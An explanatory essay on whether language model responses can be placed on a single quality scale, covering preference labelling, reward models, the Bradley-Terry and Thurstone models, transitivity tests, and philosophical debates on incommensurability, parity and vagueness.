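# Can language model outputs be ranked on a single scale of quality?

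## How responses come to be compared and scored

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, one fragment at a time. The user's text, usually a request, is the prompt, and the text the model returns is the response. Developers need to know which responses are good so they can train models to produce better ones and decide which model to release. They usually compare responses and convert the comparisons into scores, with higher scores for better responses. Doing so assumes that any two responses can be placed on a single scale of quality.

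The assumption that responses can be ranked on a single scale looks harmless for some prompts. A question about who is president has a right answer, and anyone can check a response against it. But a request for a poem is open-ended, meaning that it has many good responses and no single correct one. Both statistics and ethics bear on whether a single scale can cover such requests. Statistics studies when comparisons yield a consistent set of numbers, and philosophers in ethics have long disagreed about whether all good things can be ranked against each other.

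### From a request to a score

Suppose someone asks a language model for a short poem to read at a friend's retirement party. The model chooses each fragment of text partly at random, so running the same prompt twice gives two different poems. Say one is rhymed and comic, about alarm clocks and golf, and the other is unrhymed and quieter, about a last walk through the office. Lambert (2026) gives a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods described here. He asked two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, received two competent poems, and asked his readers which was better without answering the question himself.

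A labeller is a person who rates or compares responses, often as paid work. The labeller reads a prompt and two responses to it, then marks a preference, often on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for recording a tie. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected". They could instead ask for a separate rating of each response from 1 to 5, but Lambert reports that training on comparisons is the common practice. He says comparisons work partly because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer themselves.

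A comparison doesn't show whether the chosen response is good, since both may be poor or even wrong. It also doesn't show why the labeller chose it. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a labeller may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the training data record only which response won. If the comic poem wins, the labeller may have liked its rhymes or its length, or it may have reminded them of a friend who plays golf.

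A model produces too many responses during training for labellers to read, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it by adding a small final layer to an existing language model, then train it on many recorded comparisons so that chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The standard procedure uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe most later work followed, developers used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

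The finished reward model can score poems that no labeller has seen. It might give the comic poem 1.3 and the quiet one 0.4. These scores have no unit. The gap of 0.9 means that the model predicts a labeller would choose the comic poem about 71 times in 100, and scores of 101.3 and 100.4 would give the same prediction.

Scores can also come from a model judge, a language model that a developer asks to rate or compare responses, with written instructions much like those a labeller would get. One widely known set of instructions, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider, and the judge gives a verdict of A, B or a tie. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that one from a model judge costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgments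 are noisy but have little systematic bias, while those of model judges are steadier but more biased. For example, several studies he cites found that models tend to rate their own responses above those of other models.

The remaining source is a checkable reward. Without a labeller or reward model, a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and return 1 or 0, or run tests on computer code. A program could also check that the retirement poem has eight lines, or that every line starts with the letter g, but these checks don't cover most of what the user cares about.

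### What the scores are for

The simplest use of scores is to pick the best of several responses. For example, the model writes sixteen poems and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers also filter training data by score, keeping the highest-scoring responses as examples for a model to imitate. Leaderboards rank models using judgments of their responses. On Arena, a public leaderboard site, users compare the responses of two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie.

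Training and evaluation thus rely on the same operation. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics are the same kind of program, one that reads a text and returns a "goodness score". Yet by his count, fewer than a tenth of the papers each field cites come from the other. If the assumption of a single scale is wrong for some kinds of request, the error affects both the training of a model and the tests meant to catch bad training.

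The leading companies do not publish full accounts of how they train their models, so it is only partly known how widely each kind of score is used in 2026. The published recipes combine these kinds of score. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025 whose training is unusually well documented, was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then with a final round that mixed checkable rewards with reward models trained on preferences. Since then, reinforcement learning has used a growing share of the computing power for training, and much of that growth has come from checkable tasks.

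For requests without a checkable answer, recent work has moved towards rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four major Chinese models (Kimi K2, Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4). GLM-5's developers list creativity, expressiveness and coherence among their criteria for chat and role-play, and DeepSeek-V4's developers report using a model judge as the reward model for hard-to-verify tasks. Part of the motive is dissatisfaction with reward models that return only a number. *C2* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to write and apply rubrics, cites evidence that such reward models respond to superficial features of a text and do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on.

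Model judges are not clearly better at picking the right response, though. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, tested more than 100 reward models and model judges, mostly on picking the one correct response out of four. The best model judge averaged 77.2 out of 100 and the best conventional reward model 76.7. Models have changed since those mid-2025 results, but in late 2026 Lambert wrote that model judges tend to trail reward models on such tests.

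Responses scored on several criteria can still be placed on a single scale. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that, with rubric rewards, a model judge assesses each criterion separately and the training program then combines the results into one number. A rubric for the retirement poem might give three points for warmth, two for brevity and one for rhyme. A person or a model has to choose those weights, and every poem can then be ranked by its total score.

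### Three meanings of "a single scale"

People may mean different things by a scale of quality, and the differences are easiest to see with ordinary measurements. The finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so second place may be a fraction of a second behind first or a full minute. The labels 1, 10 and 50 would carry the same information as 1, 2 and 3. Answers to a customer survey, coded from 1 for "very unhappy" to 5 for "very happy", are usually ordinal too, although companies average them as if the steps were equal.

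Temperature in degrees Celsius forms an interval scale, so a rise from 10 to 15 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 25. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention.

The most modest claim about responses is that responses to the same prompt can be ranked. If so, one can rank the two retirement poems, and a developer needs nothing more than such a ranking to show the user the best of sixteen poems.

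A stronger claim is that the gaps between scores are meaningful, so that one poem can be slightly better than a second and far better than a third. Reinforcement learning uses these gaps, because the training program adjusts the model more strongly the further a response's score is from a baseline such as the average. Meta used gaps more directly in training the reward model for Llama 2, its 2023 language model. If labellers rated the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, for example, the procedure pushed their scores further apart than if the ratings were 5 and 4. Meta dropped this method for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at larger scale. That is weak evidence about whether the gaps are real, since the reward model may have learned them from the comparisons alone.

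The most demanding claim is that scores mean the same thing across prompts, so that a poem scored 0.8 is a better response to its request than a recipe scored 0.6 is to its own. Ranking the responses to each prompt does not establish this, just as finishing third in a village fun run and third in an Olympic final does not make two runners equally fast. Measuring the gaps between responses is not enough either. Two thermometers with different, unknown zero points can both measure how much a room has warmed, but their readings cannot show which of two rooms is warmer. Reward models have a similar limitation because they learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which do not determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's.

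A worked example in Lambert shows the practical difference. A developer has five prompts with four responses each, and wants to keep five responses as training examples. The reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
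| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the developer keeps the best response to each prompt, the selected responses have scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and choosing them requires only a ranking within each row. If the developer instead keeps the five highest-scoring responses in the whole table, two come from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5. If prompt 5 is the request for a retirement poem, we can't tell from the table whether the poems dropped out because they were weaker than the other responses or because this reward model gives poems low scores in general.

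### Whether a scale exists and whether judgments reveal it

Each of these claims can be about the responses themselves or about how people and models judge them. Whether the comic poem is better than the quiet one for this party is a separate question from whether labellers' choices, a model judge's verdicts or a reward model's scores accurately reflect which is better. To return to the comparison with temperature, a person who moves one hand from iced water and the other from hot water into the same lukewarm basin gets two conflicting impressions of how warm it is. The conflict shows that hands measure temperature poorly, but not that the water has no temperature.

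How much labellers agree, and how consistently they choose, does not establish or refute a scale of quality. If they always chose the longer response, their choices would agree perfectly and never form a cycle, and a reward model could learn them almost without error, but the resulting scale would measure length.

This is why real results can usually be read in more than one way. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models to predict the choices in a well-known set of human comparisons from Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The labellers may have chosen carelessly, the models may have been too weak, or neither response may have been better in many of the pairs. When the researchers also gave the models the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt, the best score rose to 0.84, so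 at least part of the shortfall was due to the models. But a model that predicts choices better because it knows a response's length may have learned more about labellers' habits than about quality.

Preferring one output doesn't make it better, since a person can knowingly prefer the worse of two poems. Lambert notes that the whole method assumes preferences exist, but some behavioural economists hold that a "preference" is a tool researchers use to summarise habits, norms and duties, and need not correspond to anything in a person's mind. A minority of economists leave open whether preferences exist but hold that they would be too hard to measure anyway, because people also have preferences about their own preferences and about one another's. Gehrmann claims that no single objective number can represent the value of a generated text, though he says so in passing and relies on earlier work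 for support.

More labellers, clearer instructions and stronger model judges improve the chance of detecting an order between responses if there is one, but they don't establish that there is one. If neither of two retirement poems is better and they are not equally good, a hundred labellers will still split, perhaps 60 to 40, and a reward model trained on their votes will still score one poem higher.

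## What must hold for comparisons to yield one score

Suppose a reader compares sixteen retirement poems two at a time and never changes a verdict. Scores can represent the verdicts if the verdicts meet two conditions. The first is completeness: of any two poems, one is better or they are equally good. The second is transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015), a set of lecture notes for economists, gives the standard theorem that numbers can represent an ordering over a finite set if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive.

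The conditions are enough because each poem's score can be the number of poems it is at least as good as, counting itself. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity makes A at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's score cannot be lower. If A is strictly better, its score is higher because A's count includes A and B's does not. The conditions are also necessary, because numbers have both properties. For example, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, A's score would have to be higher than itself.

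Infinite sets need a further condition, but the theorem covers responses because there are only finitely many texts below any given length. However, it gives only an ordinal scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that any change to the numbers that keeps their order represents the preferences equally well. For example, squaring the sixteen scores would keep their order.

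Developers also never have a verdict on every pair. Dean shows that scores can still fit the available verdicts if those verdicts contain no cycle, but a higher score then no longer implies a better item. Suppose the reader has said only that A beats B and that C beats D. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D fit those verdicts, and so do scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3. The two sets rank A and C in opposite orders, although nobody has compared them.

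### The Bradley-Terry model

Real labellers disagree, and the same person may choose differently on different days. If 73 of 100 labellers pick the comic poem, the theorem cannot be applied until someone decides how to turn votes into a verdict. Taking the majority's choice would erase the difference between 51 votes and 99. The Bradley-Terry model keeps that information by linking scores to the chance of winning:

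P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who called the quantities he estimated "playing strengths". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952.

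To train a reward model, a program computes a penalty for each recorded comparison, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the comic poem scores 1.3 and the quiet one 0.4, the penalty is 0.34 when the labeller chose the comic poem and 1.24 when they chose the quiet one. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

The formula assumes that presentation order makes no difference. If A beats B 73% of the time, then B beats A 27% of the time, whichever the judge reads first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) explains that model judges can break this rule because some favour a response for its position. A judge might give the comic poem a 60% chance of winning when it comes first, and the quiet poem a 60% chance when that comes first. No pair of scores fits both answers, so the paper corrects for position before fitting scores.

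Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask what one has to believe about labellers for the formula to be right. They set out three assumptions:

1. Each response to a prompt has a fixed underlying value.
2. Each labeller adds a personal deviation to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total.
3. The difference between a labeller's deviations for two responses follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve.

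Suppose the comic poem's value is 1.3 and the quiet poem's is 0.4. A labeller picks the comic poem unless their deviations favour the quiet one by more than the difference, 0.9. If the net deviation towards the quiet poem follows a standard logistic distribution, it falls below a number t with probability 1/(1 + exp(−t)), so the labeller picks the comic poem 71% of the time. Replacing 0.9 with r(A) − r(B) gives the Bradley-Terry model.

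The third assumption is consistent if each deviation independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that statisticians often use for the largest of many values. It can look inconsistent because the difference in deviations between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and colleagues answer that these two differences are not independent, since both involve the deviation for B.

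The derivation assumes a fixed value for each response, so it can't show that such values exist. It also treats a labeller's love of rhyme as a deviation from the poem's value, just as it would an accidental click. Sun and colleagues note that one can derive the same formula by placing the randomness in each comparison instead of in the labellers. A 73% win rate could therefore mean that 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A, or that everyone leans towards A but sometimes picks B.

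Assuming a common spread of deviations affects what the gaps mean. A gap measures how reliably labellers pick one response over another, which may differ from how much better that response is. If two recipes are identical except that one misspells "flour", and 99 labellers in 100 choose the correctly spelled one, the gap is 4.6. If 80 in 100 choose a superb poem over a clumsy one, and the other 20 dislike the superb poem's style, the gap is only 1.4.

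### Thurstone's version

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927. It makes the same first two assumptions but uses the normal (Gaussian) curve instead of the logistic curve. The chance that A beats B is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of r(A) − r(B). According to Sun and colleagues, practitioners came to prefer the Bradley-Terry form because it fitted data better and made the mathematics easier.

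The two models are hard to tell apart. Take a row of five poems in which each beats the next 73.1% of the time. The models make these predictions for poems further apart in the row:

| Distance in the row | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 places | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 places | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 4 places | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone differ most, in relative terms, in how often they predict upsets. The last poem beats the first 1.8% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 0.7% under Thurstone, and a developer would need several hundred votes on that pair to see the difference. The choice of curve matters little for most purposes, but both models assume that each response has one value, with the same kind of noise around each, and that assumption has much larger consequences.

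### Predictions that can fail

If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores A one point above B and B one point above C. A is then two points above C, so the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has yet compared the two. If labellers chose A over C only 75% of the time, with enough votes to rule out chance, no Bradley-Terry scores would fit all three results.

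The number of such predictions grows with the number of responses. Sixteen poems form 120 pairs, each with its own win rate. As Fang and colleagues explain, Bradley-Terry scores for n items have only n − 1 free parameters, so 15 numbers must account for all 120 rates.

A result of 75% would also count against Thurstone's curve, which predicts 89%. But some other curve might fit, so statisticians use a weaker condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, that holds for every curve in the family. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. When both rates are 73%, A must beat C at least 73% of the time, so 75% would pass and 65% would fail.

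Any model with a fixed value for each response and independent noise of the same kind around each value meets this condition. If A's value is at least B's and B's is at least C's, then A's lead over C is at least as large as A's lead over B or B's lead over C, and a larger lead never means fewer wins. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, show that many patterns of win rates satisfy the condition but fit the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models poorly. They also prove that the error in estimated win rates shrinks about as fast with more data under this weaker condition as under those models, though the best estimator is harder to compute.

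*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, defines two weaker versions of strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The strong version requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least the smaller rate, 60%, and weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%. The Bradley-Terry model requires a specific rate, about 86%. A cycle of majority choices, as in rock-paper-scissors, violates even the weak version.

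Responses can violate strong stochastic transitivity and still fit on a single scale, because the noise may differ from one response to another. Suppose poems A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and labellers disagree far more about A than about the other two (their opinions follow normal curves with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5). Then A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time, so it fails here even though each poem has a fixed average value and the majority always prefers the poem with the higher one.

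Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the strong version on the choices of seven open-weight language models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings. For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far the strongest item's win rate over the weakest fell short of what the condition requires. They then compared the average shortfall with what chance would produce if the model had one ordering and independent noise. They rejected that explanation in nearly all cases, and the violations remained significant for every model and task when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

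Cities can be ranked by population, so the violations on city populations must come from the models' judgments. The same violations on jokes therefore don't show, by themselves, that jokes have no order of funniness, though they do show that one score per joke with equal, independent noise poorly describes how these models choose.

Ordinary training data seldom allow a test for cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because the test needs repeated votes on all three pairs. The rankings used for InstructGPT do compare several responses to the same prompt, but a labeller who ranks responses in a single list can't produce a cycle, even if judging the pairs one at a time would have produced one.

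### Scoring responses that labellers compared only once

The leaderboard site Arena compares whole language models, each of them many times. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. This is close to the original use of the Bradley-Terry model, for ranking players and teams. In a typical reward-modelling data set, however, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

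Separate scores also wouldn't make sense with so little data. If A beat B in their only comparison, the score gap that best fits the result is infinite, since any finite gap gives B some chance of winning. There are also no comparisons connecting A and B to the other responses. Fang and colleagues note that ranking all the items requires a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other.

Reward models avoid the problem by learning one scoring rule for all responses. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features of the text, and the reward model turns the embedding into a score. If poems that mention the retiree's own habits tend to win across thousands of comparisons, the rule gives a new poem a higher score for mentioning them too. Statisticians have long used this approach in sport, where a team's line-up or budget can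 help predict its strength before it has played. An early version from 1973 made the score a weighted sum of such features.

Sun and colleagues prove that the learned gaps approach the true gaps as comparisons accumulate, provided that several assumptions hold in addition to the original three. A response's true value must depend only on its embedding, so the reward model cannot give different scores to two responses with the same embedding. The value must change smoothly with the embedding, so that responses with similar embeddings have similar values. The comparisons must not include too many pairs in which one response is almost certain to win. The training must also come close to the best fit that the chosen kind of network allows.

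Smoothness is a strong requirement on the embedding. A retirement poem that names the wrong person differs from a good one by a single word, but it would be embarrassing to read aloud. The reward model can learn to score the two poems differently only if the embedding places them far enough apart.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that reward modelling often needs much less than the Bradley-Terry model offers. A developer picking the best of sixteen poems doesn't need to know that one poem has a 71% chance of being preferred to another. Their target is order consistency, which means that the reward model gives the higher score to whichever response is truly better. Any order-preserving transformation of the true values meets this target, as in the theorem about the consistent reader.

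Developers cannot observe the true order, only labels that are sometimes wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that labellers err less often the further apart two outputs are in value. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases of this assumption. They prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with the labels will, with high probability, agree with the true order. But the guarantee requires agreement on more than 85% of pairs. They consider error rates of 5% to 38% realistic for human labels, and at 38% even a perfect ranking would match only 62% of the labels.

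The argument leads to a simpler training method. A standard classifier predicts from each response alone whether it won or lost its comparison, and the developer uses the classifier's confidence as the score. In more than 12,000 training runs, Sun and colleagues compared this method with Bradley-Terry training by using each trained model to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Accurate win probabilities therefore do not seem essential for picking good responses. However, the labels came from existing reward models instead of people. Each of those models gives every response one number, so the experiments had a single scale built in and cannot test whether people's judgments follow one.

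Reinforcement learning does use the gaps between scores, and it usually penalises the language model for moving far from its behaviour before this stage of training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the comic and quiet poems were equally likely before training and score 1.3 and 0.4. With β at 1, the comic poem becomes 2.5 times as likely as the quiet one. Doubling both scores keeps their order but makes the comic poem 6 times as likely. A developer could cancel the doubling by doubling β, but no choice of β cancels a change that stretches some gaps more than others. Without the penalty, the ideal model always returns the top-scoring response, whatever the gaps.

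Gaps between scores also matter because training maximises an average. If three poems score 2, 1 and 0, a model that always writes the middle one has the same average score as a model that writes the best and the worst equally often. Users would be equally happy with the two models only if they valued the middle poem as much as an even chance of the best or the worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes gambles like this as the basic way to measure gaps between preferences, an approach that Frank Ramsey pioneered and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. Labellers who compare two poems aren't asked about gambles, so a gap in Bradley-Terry scores need not match the gap that gambles would measure.

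Scores that correctly predict which outcome wins a comparison can still mislead developers who want to read them as probabilities of events. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) concerns language models that predict what will happen in an environment. Scores trained on comparisons between outcomes reflect how often an outcome wins a comparison, which is different from how often it occurs.

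A cut-off for acceptable responses also needs a fixed reference point. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a company that wants to withhold poems below a certain standard has no obvious place to draw the line. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) raises this problem and proposes training on extra labels that mark some responses as good, normal or bad. These labels tie parts of the scale to judgments of individual responses, which comparisons between poems can't supply, however many are collected.

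## Better in what respect: incommensurable values and parity

Scores can represent a ranking only if it is complete, meaning that of any two things, either one is better or they are equally good. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is always true. Most of their examples are careers, artists and desserts, but the arguments apply to anything that can be good in more than one way, including responses to the same prompt.

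### The respect of comparison

Whether law is a better career than music depends on the respect in which we compare them. Law may pay better, while music may give a person a stronger sense of purpose. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls this respect the covering consideration, and she holds that every comparison has one, even when nobody states it. Suppose you can save either your own child or two strangers. If the covering consideration is the number of lives saved, saving the strangers is exactly twice as good. If it is the goodness of saving lives, the number of lives may not settle which choice is better.

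A labeller asked only "Which response is better?" has to supply the covering consideration. For the two retirement poems, it could be how much the guests will laugh, how well the poem suits this retiree, or how good it is as poetry. Two labellers who agree on how each poem does in all these respects can still vote for different poems, because they chose different considerations. Instructions help, but a labeller told to judge overall quality in light of accuracy, depth and creativity still has to decide how to combine them.

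Sometimes the covering consideration doesn't apply to the items at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of comparing the number four with the colour blue for tastiness. Philosophers call such pairs noncomparable. Asking which of two retirement poems has fewer software bugs would be the same kind of mistake, and the remedy is to ask about a consideration that does apply to them.

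Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them. The idea goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. Two items are incomparable if no positive value relation, such as better or equally good, holds between them in the given respect. Many philosophers call two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equally good, but this section uses Chang's narrower sense, which concerns only units.

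Items can be comparable even when their values are incommensurable. Chang compares achieving a lifetime goal with enjoying a gourmet meal. The achievement does far more to make a life go well, but it is hard to believe that any unit of well-being could measure it as 6.4 times as good. Similarly, no obvious unit measures both accuracy and warmth, yet a curt response that gives a patient the right dose of a medicine is clearly better than a friendly one that gives a fatal dose.

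Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, rejects the distinction between commensurability and comparability, holding that values have both or neither. He adds that counterexamples alone can't refute him, because his argument is conceptual. But things can be ordered without a unit of measurement, as runners are by finishing place, so an argument against the distinction has to depend on something specific to value.

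If Chang is right, the lack of a common unit for accuracy and warmth doesn't prevent us from ranking responses, but it does affect how we should read the numbers. Aristotle thought that no unit measures how much beds and shoes each contribute to human flourishing, so he treated money as an artificial measure that lets people trade the things they need. Chang suggests that numerical models of value can similarly be useful approximations of differences that have no exact size. On this view, when a rubric gives a poem three points for warmth and two for brevity, the points are something like prices rather than measurements.

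### The small-improvement argument

A more serious threat to completeness comes from an argument that Joseph Raz made famous in 1986. He described a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the argument compares the two careers with a third, slightly better version of the legal one. With the details filled in, it runs as follows:

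1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical career.
4. If the original two careers were equally good, the improved legal career would be better than the musical one, since whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other.
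5. So the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

In 1958, before Raz, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument that dealt with preferences and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Chang later named it the small-improvement argument.

The same steps work for responses. Suppose someone has written a first short story and asks a language model for feedback before sending it to a magazine. A blunt response accurately lists all eight of the story's problems, without encouragement. A gentle response praises what works and explains four of the problems in a way that a beginner can use. If the covering consideration is helpfulness to this writer, a careful reader might judge that neither response is better than the other.

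If the blunt response also gave page numbers, the writer could find each problem quickly, so the new version would be better than the old one. If the blunt and gentle responses had been equally helpful, adding page numbers would make the blunt one more helpful than the gentle one. But the reader was weighing candour against encouragement, and page numbers don't seem to settle that comparison.

No set of scores can fit all three judgments. If the blunt and gentle responses have the same score, the version with page numbers must score higher than both. If their scores differ, one of them is already ahead.

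The argument needs only one improvement that fails to make the improved item better than the other, and a larger improvement might succeed. If the blunt response also showed the writer how to fix the ending, it could become the more helpful one. Not every pair of very different things has this structure, either. Chang allows that coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate could be equally enjoyable. Enjoyment may be so coarse that any improvement to one drink makes it more enjoyable than the other. An open-ended request therefore doesn't guarantee that some of the responses to it can't be ranked.

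### Ignorance and vagueness

The premises are about which career or response is better, but our evidence is about which seems better. Ignorance could explain the difference. Perhaps one response is more helpful, or the two are exactly equal, and the reader can't tell. For example, the reader doesn't know whether blunt criticism will make this writer revise the story or give up. If learning this would settle how the responses compare, they already had a ranking.

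Chang replies with a case where the person choosing knows everything relevant. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) retells Chang's example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet when all that matters is how good each tastes to you. You have tried both, and neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie but doesn't make it tastier than the sorbet. Chang argues that ignorance can't explain this, since you are the authority on what tastes good to you.

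The pie and sorbet example is persuasive but not decisive, because people may compare things of the same kind more precisely than things of different kinds. A listener can notice that one violin is slightly louder than another and still be unsure whether either is louder than a drum, even though all three can be ranked by loudness. Tasters might be similarly imprecise when comparing pie with sorbet. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, reports that most philosophers in the field think some choices would stay hard even with full information, and that a minority attribute the difficulty to ignorance.

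Some philosophers give a separate argument for completeness, based on the logic of comparative words. They hold that this logic requires that, for any two things, one is at least as tall, as red or as good as the other. They still have to explain why, when neither of two things seems better, a small improvement to one doesn't seem to make it better than the other. They can appeal to ignorance or vagueness.

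John Broome defends the vagueness explanation in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. The word "bald" has borderline cases, and counting hairs doesn't remove them. "Better" has borderline cases too. Broome treats a vague word as a set of precise meanings, which he calls sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and borderline if it is true on only some.

For the short story, suppose the blunt response rates 9 for completeness and 3 for encouragement, while the gentle one rates 5 and 8. Suppose also that "helpful" is vague about how much completeness counts, so that any weight from 50% to 60% is an acceptable way to make the word precise, with the rest going to encouragement. At 50%, the gentle response scores higher, by 6.5 to 6.0. At 60%, the blunt one scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.2. Adding page numbers might raise the blunt response's completeness from 9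 to 9.3, but at 50% it would still score lower than the gentle one, by 6.15 to 6.5.

On this account, the small-improvement argument fails because two of its premises are not definitely true. It is borderline whether the blunt response is better than the gentle one, and it remains borderline after the improvement. Every acceptable weight gives a complete ranking, so it is definitely true that one response is better or they are equally good, even though nothing determines which. A developer who picks a weight of 55% gets a single scale, but many other scales fit the word "helpful" equally well.

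Broome (1997), *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, originally argued for this view using what he called the collapsing principle. If it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then X is better. His example was naming a Canberra suburb after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye was greater, but not false that Exe was, you should name the suburb after Exe without hesitating. The principle rules out a vague-edged zone in which neither item is better. Since "better" plainly has vague edges, Broome concluded that throughout the zone it is vague which item is better.

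He has since accepted a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for holidays but doesn't care about size beyond that. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not better than France for Elson's holiday, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is definitely better. But France could be definitely better only if it were definitely large, which it isn't.

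Broome still finds the principle plausible in ordinary cases, but now puts more weight on gradation. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who must choose between caring for his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. As the journey becomes safer, the case for leaving should grow steadily stronger. Vagueness explains this, because leaving is better on more and more sharpenings. In the short-story example, the page numbers raise the share of acceptable weights that favour the blunt response from 44% to 62%. If instead there is a zone where leaving is definitely neither better nor worse than staying, a safer journey seems to make no difference within it. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without using the collapsing principle.

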